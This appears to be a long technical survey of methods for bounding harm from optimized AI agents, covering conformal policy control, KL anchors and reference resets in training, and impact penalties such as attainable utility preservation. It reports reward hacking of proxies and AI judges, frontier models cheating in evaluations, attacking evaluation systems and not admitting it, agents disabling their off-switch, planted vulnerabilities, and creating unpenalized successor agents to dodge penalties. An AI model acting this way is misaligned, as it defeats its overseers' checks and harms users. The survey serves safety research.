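average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how unstable the search is. It is the average proportional change in the chosen β when one calibration record replaces another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 1%, the bound is 5.95%. With α at one in a million and the same ε, the bound is about 1%, or 10,000 times the target. A stricter target can make up for some instability, but for very small risks the search has to be extraordinarily stable.

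β caps likelihood ratios, so doubling it can at most double or halve the probability of any action. A small change in the chosen limit therefore can't cause a large change in behavior. With other control parameters, a developer would have to establish this separately.

The theorem also requires that losses have a maximum, that the safe policy's average loss really is at most α, and that the environment is stationary. Stationary here means that the mix of situations stays the same and, as with quantilizers, that an action's loss does not depend on which policy chose it. Prinster and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the mix and recalibrating when they occur. The developer must also be able to compute an action's probability under both policies.

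The exact weights would take far too long to compute because they involve every ordering of the data. The working algorithm instead treats all past policies as a single mixture and estimates the largest weight from a sample. The theorem covers the exact weights, so experiments are needed to check whether the approximation is good enough.

Even with exact weights, the guarantee covers only average risk. If 1 request in 50 involves a live database, an agent that mishandles half of those requests and nothing else has a harm rate of 1%. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration records, so an unlucky record can produce a limit that is too loose. *Conformal Risk Training* notes that many real applications are sensitive to tail risks, the rare outcomes with the largest losses, and develops methods to control these instead of the average.

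### Three experiments

The medical experiment tested only the rule for searching from safe to aggressive settings, without a reference policy. Prinster and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions from a collection of about 4,850. GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims, and the method deleted claims whose confidence scores fell below a threshold. The loss was the fraction of remaining claims that were false.

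This loss can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. If an answer contains one true claim and one false claim, and the false claim has the higher confidence score, a stricter threshold can delete only the true claim, raising the fraction of false claims from one half to one. Standard conformal risk control assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss, so its guarantee doesn't apply.

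For targets from 0.5% to 10%, the new rule held the false fraction, averaged over 25 random splits of the data, at or below the target. It also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more. GPT-3.5-Turbo had labeled the claims by comparing them with reference answers, so any mistakes in its labels carry over to the false fraction that the rule controls.

The second experiment did use a reference policy. A program learned to predict the motion of a robot arm, the noise from an airfoil or people's use of medical care, and chose which data points to learn from next. It began with 48 points, about ten of them for calibration, and added ten more one at a time. It tended to choose points where its predictions were uncertain. Prinster and colleagues made the task harder by marking unusual points as likely to be off limits, so this tendency led to more violations.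 With a target of 20%, conformal policy control kept violations under control while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without any limit.

The third experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters wrote sequences of 32 symbols. Sequences scored points for containing four hidden patterns but were worthless if they contained a forbidden pair of adjacent symbols. To get a safe policy, Prinster and colleagues fine-tuned the model on improvements found by an earlier search, which had scored about 100,000 sequences. They then trained it for 20 more rounds to prefer higher-scoring sequences.

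Without a limit, more than 80% of the sequences soon broke the rule. Conformal policy control kept that rate down, and moderate limits gave slightly better results than no limit at all, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on worthless sequences. These moderate limits had a tolerance above 60%, which is reasonable when a violation wastes one simulated test but is not a guide for limiting actions that hurt people.

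In a supplementary test on a two-dimensional problem, Prinster and colleagues set a 40% target for violations. The method kept violations below the target, while a standard optimizer exceeded it at all three settings they tried and earned no more reward.

Limiting risk improved performance in these tests because violations were useless. When a harmful shortcut earns a higher score, as in the maintenance example, a limit will usually lower the score. The experiments also do not show how the method would work for agents that use software on their own. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate phones. It aims to limit the rate of harmful actions among those the agent carries out, and it can withhold an action instead of changing the policy.

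### What a weak reference can achieve

Suppose a weak reference policy does something useful once in 1,000 tries, and an optimized policy may make no action more than 50 times as probable as it is under the reference. The optimized policy can then succeed at most 5% of the time, however capable it is. If the reference policy does harm once in 100,000 tries, the same limit allows the optimized policy to do harm up to once in 2,000 tries.

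When both rates reach their limits, the agent does harm once for every 100 successes, just as the reference did. Letting it try again after each failure doesn't improve this ratio. Twenty independent tries raise its chance of success to 64% and its chance of harm to about 1%.

By the rule behind the q schedule, a reference with success rate s and harm rate p permits a factor of h/p if the user accepts a harm rate of h, so

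success rate ≤ h × s/p.

The important factor is how much less often the reference does harm than good. The table compares four invented references for a user who accepts harm in 1 of every 10,000 decisions.

| Reference | Success rate | Harm rate | Successes per harm | Permitted factor | Agent's success rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and cautious | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
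| Weak and careless | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Strong | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| Strong and careful | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 100% |

The weak and cautious reference is no better than the strong one, because going back to it lowered success and harm by the same factor. It also requires more sampling, since an agent that draws from the safe policy may need about 100 draws for each action it accepts, whereas it can simply imitate the strong reference. The strong and careful reference is better than both. A weaker reference is an advantage only if the ability to do harm falls faster than the ability to do good.

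### How many records a small risk needs

The imaginary worst-case action puts a floor under the amount of data. If the record contains no losses at all, the estimate passes only when

n ≥ r(B/α − 1),

where n is the number of calibration records and r is the largest actual ratio. For a yes-or-no harm and a tolerance of one in a million, this comes to about a million records at r = 1, before the agent has departed from the reference at all. At r = 50 it comes to about 50 million. A guarantee with 95% confidence, instead of one that holds on average, would take roughly three times as many.

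An agent that completes 1,000 tasks a day would take 137 years to produce 50 million records. A service that handles a million requests a day would take 50 days, but someone would also have to judge whether each response did harm.

Recorded harm tightens the limit further. If the record contains k harmful actions and all of them get the largest weight, the permitted ratio is roughly

r = αn/(k + 1).

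If none of a million recorded actions is harmful and the tolerance is 1 in 10,000, the permitted factor is 100. One harmful action reduces it to 50, and nine reduce it to 10.

When there are too few records for any departure, the algorithm falls back on the safe policy, which is sensible but doesn't show that the safe policy meets the target. The greater danger is applying a tolerance chosen for everyday mistakes to rare catastrophes. Suppose a developer accepts 1% harm and has 10,000 records. A catastrophe that the safe policy causes once in a million tries has only a 1% chance of appearing in them. If the algorithm then allowed a factor of 50, the catastrophe's probability could rise to 1 in 20,000 without affecting the calibration.

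Giving catastrophes a larger loss doesn't remove the problem, because the number of entries required grows with B. If the worst case is $1 billion and the user accepts an average loss of $100 per decision, even a clean record needs 10 million entries at r = 1. With an absolute ceiling that reliably kept the worst case to $10 million, a clean record would need only 100,000 entries to calibrate the relative limit.

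Better sampling can also reduce the number of samples needed. *SCARCE* (2026) gives an example in which estimating a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 takes 10 million ordinary samples, but only about 100,000 with a method that approaches the failure in stages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activity to identify unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure, and spends more of its samples on those. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) samples from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then reweights the results to recover the failures' original probability.

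All of these methods need a definition of the failure, and the staged methods also need some sign that it is getting closer. A catastrophe that looks like ordinary work until the last step may give no such sign. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

### When weakness is a form of safety

Some harms require several difficult steps, and a model that can't do those steps is much easier to certify. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that start a model at each step of a dangerous task and record whether it gets past that step. If a harm requires four steps in a single unbroken run, and the model fails all 24 tests of each step (96 in all), the paper's formula lets a developer conclude with 95% confidence that the model's chance of completing the run is at most one in a million.

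To leave room for a 50-fold increase, the developer would need 252 failed tests, compared with tens of millions of ordinary records. However, the 50-fold limit must cover the whole run, because limits on separate steps multiply. A 50-fold limit on each of four steps would allow a 6.25-million-fold increase (50⁴) over the run.

The number of tests needed also depends on the agent's persistence. If the agent gets 1,000 attempts at individual steps and keeps its progress after each failure, holding the risk to one in a million takes about 43,000 failed tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a step in deployment than in testing, which the tests can't establish.

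This kind of evidence favors using a weak model as the reference, because a capable model will probably pass some of the steps, and the developer must then go back to estimating how often it would choose to take them. But the evidence covers only the route that was tested. It does not cover harms that need no skill, such as deleting the wrong folder, and a weak model may well be worse on those.

A developer also cannot assume that an older or smaller model behaves better. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear trend in attempted cheating as capability increased, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude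 Opus 4.7. If a user would accept cheating in only 1% of such tasks, none of these models could serve as the safe policy. Even a perfect record over 475 runs would permit a factor of only 4.8. In another AISI test, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the two older OpenAI models did behave better than the newer one.

The record should include attempted harm as well as completed harm. In one AISI test, a setup mistake made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The systems were secure, so it did no damage, and a loss that counted only damage would have scored the run as harmless.

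Suppose a reference attempts something harmful in 1 of every 100 tasks, but only 1 in 10,000 attempts succeeds. It then completes a harmful act in one task in a million. If it gets a tool that makes every attempt succeed, that rate rises to 1 in 100, although the model itself hasn't changed. A reference that rarely attempts harm is a better choice because its safety doesn't depend on its attempts failing.

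Calibration also requires someone to notice the attempts. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. It also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. If reviewers catch only half the harmful actions in a record, the true harm rate can be twice the tolerance. If they miss one kind of harm entirely, calibration puts no limit on it, no matter how long the record is.

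An older model is therefore a good reference when it has a long record on the same kind of work, with the same tools and access, and when reviewers could recognize the harms that matter. It should do much more good per harmful attempt than the newer model would, and succeed often enough that raising its success rate by the permitted factor makes it useful. If the older model just fails more often at everything, the developer would do better to calibrate against the newer model.

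## Reference resets in language-model training: what an old anchor costs

Developers who train language models also have to choose between an older reference and a newer one, often several times in a single training run. As reinforcement learning improves a model, the reference it started from becomes weak by comparison. Some developers keep the policy anchored to that reference, some replace it with a recent copy of the policy, and some remove the anchor. Comparing their results gives some idea of how much less useful a model is when it stays anchored to an old reference.

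### The penalty and the reset

Most of these developers use a penalty instead of a hard cap. Training maximizes

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where r is the proxy reward. The coefficient β is now a price, not a ratio limit. At β = 0.2, it pays to use another nat only if that brings at least 0.2 more reward. The ideal policy under this penalty is

π*(a) = π₀(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. For every policy π,

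E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The term β log Z is the same for all policies, and KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest when π = π*.

In a reference reset, the current policy becomes the new reference. The measured KL divergence drops to zero and training continues. If every stage reaches its ideal solution, then after k stages

π_k ∝ π_(k−1) e^(r/β) ∝ π_(k−2) e^(2r/β) ∝ … ∝ π₀ e^(kr/β).

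Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is also the ideal solution of a single stage with the coefficient β/k.

Suppose the original reference carries out a harmful plan once in a million attempts, and the plan gets a reward of 1 while everything else gets 0. At β = 0.2, each stage multiplies the plan's odds by e⁵, or about 148.

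| Stage | Plan's probability | KL from the current reference | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats | 0.0006 nats |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.09 nats | 0.19 nats |
| 3 | 77% | 2.4 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.25 nats | 13.8 nats |

Each stage looks tightly limited. Even the sum of the first three stages is only 2.5 nats, a quarter of the true distance from the original reference. Without resets, the plan's probability would have stayed at 0.015% however long training went on.

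The same arithmetic applies to useful behavior. If the original reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a fixed anchor at β = 0.2 limits the ideal policy to a 13% success rate. One reset raises the limit to 96%.

### Why resets beat a weaker penalty

If the β/k equivalence fully described the effect of resets, a smaller coefficient could replace them. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summarizing Reddit posts. They used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They optimized policies against the proxies, usually resetting the reference every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's summary to the dataset's reference summary.

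| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They also compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which should have the same ideal solution as five stages of resets. At step 1,200, when the run with resets had finished six stages, the two proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. No fixed coefficient they tried did as well as resets. Lowering the coefficient to β/i in stage i helped, but did worse than resets.

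Their explanation is that the equivalence describes only where training ends if it runs to completion, not how it gets there. At the start of each stage, the reward rose quickly and the gradient norm, which measures how steeply reward changes with the model's weights, jumped. After the reward leveled off, the gradient norm fell and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own answers, so the next stage started where the proxy was more reliable.

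Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward. If two nearly identical answers get very different proxy rewards, but true reward changes smoothly, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. Training past the point where reward levels off tends to move the policy to regions where the proxy reward is flatter. Their proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which text doesn't have, so the support for their argument comes mainly from the experiments. They acknowledge that a proxy could be wrong across a broad, flat region, where this effect would give no protection.

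The advantage was less consistent on a second task, following general instructions. Resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, slightly worse at 1.5 billion, and worse at 3 billion (49.2% against 52.8%). When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5-billion experiment with three different starting models and reward models, resets did better only with the most accurate reward model. Three runs are very few, but they suggest that resets help when the reward model is accurate and don't compensate for an inaccurate one.

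Ackermann and colleagues then dropped the KL penalty and penalized the gradient norm directly. They trained models on grade-school math problems, using either a program that checked the final answer or an AI judge.

| Training | 0.5B, answer check | 1.5B, answer check | 0.5B, AI judge | 1.5B, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
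| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the answer check, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 percentage points and had almost no effect on the larger model's. With the AI judge, the larger model needed some kind of penalty, because without one it learned to exploit the judge and its accuracy fell far below its starting level. The KL coefficient was not tuned for this task, so a better setting might have reduced accuracy less. Still, how much an anchor lowers or protects accuracy clearly depends on how easy the reward is to exploit.

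### Reasoning models: removing the anchor or moving it

Much of the training that produced reasoning models in 2025 used rewards that a program could check. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty. It argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point. That is really an argument that the penalty would hinder learning. The better reason to think it unnecessary is that the recipe checks the final answer instead of using a learned reward model, which a policy can exploit.

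The recipe brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, compared with 30% for a standard method. But the ablation attributes the 20-point difference to five other changes and has no entry for removing the penalty.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of open reasoning models, describes a more direct test by the developers of Skywork-OR1. When they added a KL penalty to the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the divergence soon fell toward zero and the AIME score leveled off. They left the penalty out of their final recipe. The survey also reports that two other projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept the penalty and still improved substantially.

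The Chinese developer DeepSeek instead replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, using β = 0.001 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The R1-Zero model trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 stages, so the equivalent single-stage coefficient is about 0.00004. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek says the policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. It published no comparison with a fixed reference.

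DeepSeek also notes that penalizing the total KL of an answer may discourage long answers. This is a drawback of measuring KL over a whole episode, which Cohen and colleagues recommend for safety.

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) also resets the reference. In *Scaling Up RL*, a report from the same team, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) explain that the KL term can come to dominate training, so that the policy's updates shrink. They kept a small penalty (β = 0.0001) because it made training more stable and preserved variety in the model's answers. They think removing the penalty suits raw base models better than models that can already reason, like the one they started from.

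Their 1.5-billion-parameter model went through eight consecutive runs, with resets when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Extending the first run without a reset caused a sharp drop on Codeforces programming problems, while resetting and continuing with the same settings brought further gains. The finished model scored 14.7% higher on math and 13.9% higher on coding than the model it started from. These gains can't be attributed to the reference resets alone, because each reset also cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates, and between later runs the team changed the training data, the rewards and the number of answers sampled per problem.

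The clearest comparison between an old anchor and a recent one is in a footnote in *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter math model until its validation score peaked, then continued training with that best version as the reference. Coefficients (β) up to 0.1 only delayed a decline in the score, and β = 1 prevented the decline but also stopped improvement. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly, though they give no figures for this result.

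They attribute the decline partly to the direction of the KL penalty, which stays small even when a policy abandons good methods. If a reference uses ten methods equally often, a policy that keeps only one of them has a KL divergence from the reference of only log 10, or about 2.3 nats. To counter this, they mix correct answers from the reference into the training data.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that a fixed anchor can also make learning extremely slow. In their example, the base model already gives the best answer at least one time in six. A basic reinforcement learning algorithm at first shifts probability toward other answers, so average reward rises while the best answer almost disappears. The number of steps needed to recover it can grow exponentially as the developer demands a result closer to the maximum. The penalty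 must be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty doesn't prevent the collapse. With resets, each stage can have a strong penalty, because the policy needs to improve only a little before the reference moves. The example is a worst case, though Huang and colleagues expect similar collapses in real training.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues find little agreement among the recipes for leading open models. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as trained without a KL penalty and Kimi K2 as trained with one. But according to Huang, Jiang and colleagues, the method behind the Kimi models resets the reference implicitly. If so, none of the three was held to a fixed old reference. Another recipe, *fg-expo* (2026), loosens the penalty when the model's accuracy on the current batch of problems is low and tightens it when accuracy is high. The optimization budget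 therefore shrinks as measured capability rises, but the recipe is meant to speed up learning, and accuracy does not measure harm.

Together, these results are fairly good evidence that a fixed old reference can hold back a model that is learning to reason. They don't show by how much, since most of the recipes changed several things at once.

### Safety when the reference keeps moving

The experiments measured average performance, mostly on math, code and summaries, but not how often a policy did something rare and seriously harmful. The penalties in the reasoning recipes were also far too weak to serve as safety limits. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ideal policy can make an action up to e^(1/β) times as probable as under the reference. That factor is 148 at β = 0.2 and has 435 digits at β = 0.001. DeepSeek's method rescales rewards, so the formula is only a rough guide there, but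 dropping such a weak penalty gives up little protection.

DeepSeek relied more on choosing rewards that were hard to exploit. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks. In R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Stronger penalties don't necessarily prevent reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against an AI judge hacked it to a similar extent at every penalty coefficient from 0 to 0.1.

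Repeated resets can also amplify the effect of a small flaw in the reward. Suppose an ordinary solution scores 0.9, an exploit scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The original reference produces the ordinary solution half the time and the exploit once in a million attempts. After one ideal stage at β = 0.2, the policy produces the ordinary solution 99% of the time and the exploit about three times in a million. After 26 stages, it produces the exploit 47% of the time. Nearly all the benefit came from the first stage, and the later ones mainly made the exploit more common. If the exploit and the ordinary solution had scored equally, their relative frequency would never have changed.

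A developer can reset the training reference and still cap the total departure from the original model by continuing to measure KL from that model. This requires keeping the original model running, and it brings back part of the old anchor's drawback, because a hard task requires the same distance from the original model with or without resets.

The alternative is to treat each new reference as a new safe policy and test it before measuring from it. Bounding the harm rate at one in a million takes about three million harmless samples per test, so a run like R1-Zero's, with 25 resets, would need about 75 million.

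## Attainable utility preservation: limiting an agent's effects

The limits described so far act on p, the probability of a harmful action, while a ceiling on effects acts on H, the most harm a single action can do. Such a ceiling needs an impact measure, and researchers have proposed several since the mid-2010s.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits the design of an impact measure into two choices. One is the baseline, the state of the world used for comparison, such as the world if the agent had done nothing. The other is the measure of change, which gives the distance between the actual state and the baseline. The designer can then subtract the resulting number from the agent's reward as a penalty, or set a cap that forbids any action that would push the number too high.

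### Comparing the world with and without the agent

The AI that Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had in mind would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone, however powerful it was. It maximizes

U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R measures impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline is the world in which the AI never came on. To make that a real possibility, the signal that starts the AI travels along a wire with a tiny chance of interruption.

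One of their measures of change describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the most that turning on the AI changes the probability of any combination of these variables' values. They hope an AI can't gain much power without affecting some of them.

Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, compares how easily the agent could reach each possible state from the baseline and from the current state, then averages the losses across all states. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the same score to one broken vase and a hundred.

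The choice of baseline can give an agent strange incentives.

| Baseline | Point of comparison | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent takes a dish off a sushi conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back |
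| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | A driving agent can spill coffee for free, because doing nothing would have crashed the car |

Stepwise inaction avoids the first two problems, but it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the baseline at that point already includes the vase on the belt, so the breakage doesn't count as the agent's effect. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what would happen over the following steps with and without the action, assuming the agent does nothing afterward.

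### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces reachable states with achievable goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, reasoned that a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment becomes worse at many different jobs, probably including the one its designers really wanted. They gave the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalized it for changing how well it could pursue them:

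Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s)

Here R is the ordinary task reward, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward, discounted for delay, that the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. Scale is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all the auxiliary goals.

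In one of their gridworlds (small simulations on a grid of squares), a crate stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can take a short route, pushing the crate into a corner where it stays forever, or a longer route, pushing it aside. The table uses invented values for three auxiliary goals.

| Action | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Penalty | Penalty/Scale | Cost at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
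| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push crate into corner | 9 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Push crate aside | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and each step of delay reduces its value by 0.4%. If the longer route takes two extra steps, the delay lowers the reward by less than 0.01, while leaving the corner clear lowers the penalty by 0.13. If λ were below about 0.04, the agent would take the shortcut. A very large λ also fails, because reaching the goal ends the episode and with it the chance to pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals Scale, and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ, or 0.33 at this setting. When λ exceeded 1, Turner and colleagues' agent never went to the goal.

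The AUP experiments used five gridworlds, each testing for one side effect. The full version of AUP, which planned ahead using a perfect model of the environment, avoided all five. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough, which suggests that actions that hinder one goal tend to hinder many others.

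The result of the off-switch test depended on AUP penalizing gains in ability as well as losses, and on the agent looking several steps ahead. An agent facing shutdown gains ability by disabling the switch, so measures that counted only losses let it do so. Looking ahead mattered because an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next. In a simplified calculation, comparing only a single step therefore gives disabling the switch a penalty of 1 instead of about 250.

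A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that the reward ignored. The auxiliary set contained only one reward function, which came from a network trained on random exploration. The table compares AUP with the same training algorithm without a penalty.

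| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Create cells, few green cells nearby | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells, many green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Remove cells | Similar | About 75% |

A simple penalty for every changed cell prevented more side effects than AUP in the last two tasks, where nothing moved unless the agent disturbed it. In the first task, that penalty usually left the agent with no reward. As Turner and colleagues raised λ, the AUP agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

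These results were fairly strong for agents that do damage through carelessness. None of the tests involved an agent that could look for harmful actions the measure would miss.

### What a penalty allows and a ceiling forbids

Krakovna and colleagues argue for penalizing an agent's impact rather than forbidding it from ever making the starting state unreachable. Their example is making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The rule would forbid the omelette no matter how much anyone wanted it, whereas a penalty lets a large reward justify a few broken eggs. But a flawed proxy can justify a disaster in the same way. If each unit of impact subtracts one point and an exploit earns a million points, the agent will accept almost a million units of impact.

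Armstrong and Levinstein respond by limiting the reward. Suppose u lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has no impact. An ideal agent will then never choose an impact above 1/μ, because the penalty would exceed the largest possible reward. At μ = 100, the penalty acts as a ceiling of 0.01 on R. Finding the right μ is difficult. A developer could start with a very large value and lower it until the AI does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million reductions might have no effect and the next might take the AI directly from inaction to dangerous action.

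*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also limits the task reward and ranks it last, below obeying people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth and avoiding impact. The weights are far enough apart that task reward can't make up for violating a higher priority. If the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and the mildest violation scores 0.01 on the impact measure, impact needs more than 200 times the weight of the task reward. Waiting for approval also earns the agent its highest-priority reward, so an ideal agent asks before everything it does, which takes up a lot of people's time.

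A ceiling must also specify a period. A cap of one unit per step allows 1,000 units in 1,000 steps, and with the stepwise baseline, each change becomes part of the baseline as soon as the agent makes it. A lifetime ceiling prevents this accumulation. If it compares the final state with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo useful work to get back under the cap, as with the rescued vase. If it adds up the impact of every step, undoing a change uses as much of the allowance as making it, but a long-running agent eventually uses up the allowance and has to stop.

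The ceiling should cover other agents too. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, and one of their proposals deliberately uses this. Two AIs each calculate one coordinate for a laser that could deflect an asteroid, and each assumes that the other is off and that the laser will miss. An agent could also exploit other agents' impact by building a second agent that has no penalty, then doing nothing forever and incurring no further penalty itself. Critics of AUP have found situations in which this strategy avoids the penalty, so a lifetime ceiling should count whatever the agent's creations do.

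### Learning the penalty weight from observed harm

Choosing λ by hand is a problem for every version of AUP. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it automatically while the agent works. They also replace AUP's Q-values, which are hard to compute for a language-model agent, with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models that review code. At each decision, the system picks the action a with the highest value of

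U(s, a) − λ Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where U is the agent's own score for the action, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a safe baseline action such as deferring to a person. After observing the loss ℓ, a number from 0 to 1 for how bad the outcome was, the system updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the user's target for average loss and η is the step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to reverse the increase from one harmful action. Conformal policy control sets its limit from a safe policy's record, but this method learns from harm that the new agent causes.

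The guarantee applies to any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. Let λ̄ be a weight large enough to make the system always pick the baseline action, and let λ₀ be the starting weight. After n decisions,

total loss ≤ αn + (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1.

If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the system may do harm 11 more times than the target allows. Those 11 add little to the 1,500 harmful actions that a 5% target already permits over 30,000 decisions, but they matter a great deal if one harmful action is a catastrophe. Starting λ at λ̄ cuts the excess to one, but the system then lowers λ after every harmless decision and raises it again only after harm. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. The target limits how often harm happens but not how severe each harm can be.

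The proof assumes that the baseline action never does harm, that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the baseline, and that someone observes each loss accurately. Bounded delays in reporting losses only add a fixed amount to the total. Random errors that average to zero are also tolerable, but a judge that consistently misses harm can push the true rate above the target.

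The main experiment used 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite, a coding benchmark. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten reviewers, all running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project. The least thorough patch served as the safe baseline.

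The table's last column, which is not from the paper, gives the expected result of choosing between the most and least thorough patches by tossing a coin weighted to produce the same rate of vulnerable patches.

| Setting | Vulnerable patches | Issues solved | Issues solved by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
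| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No limit | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

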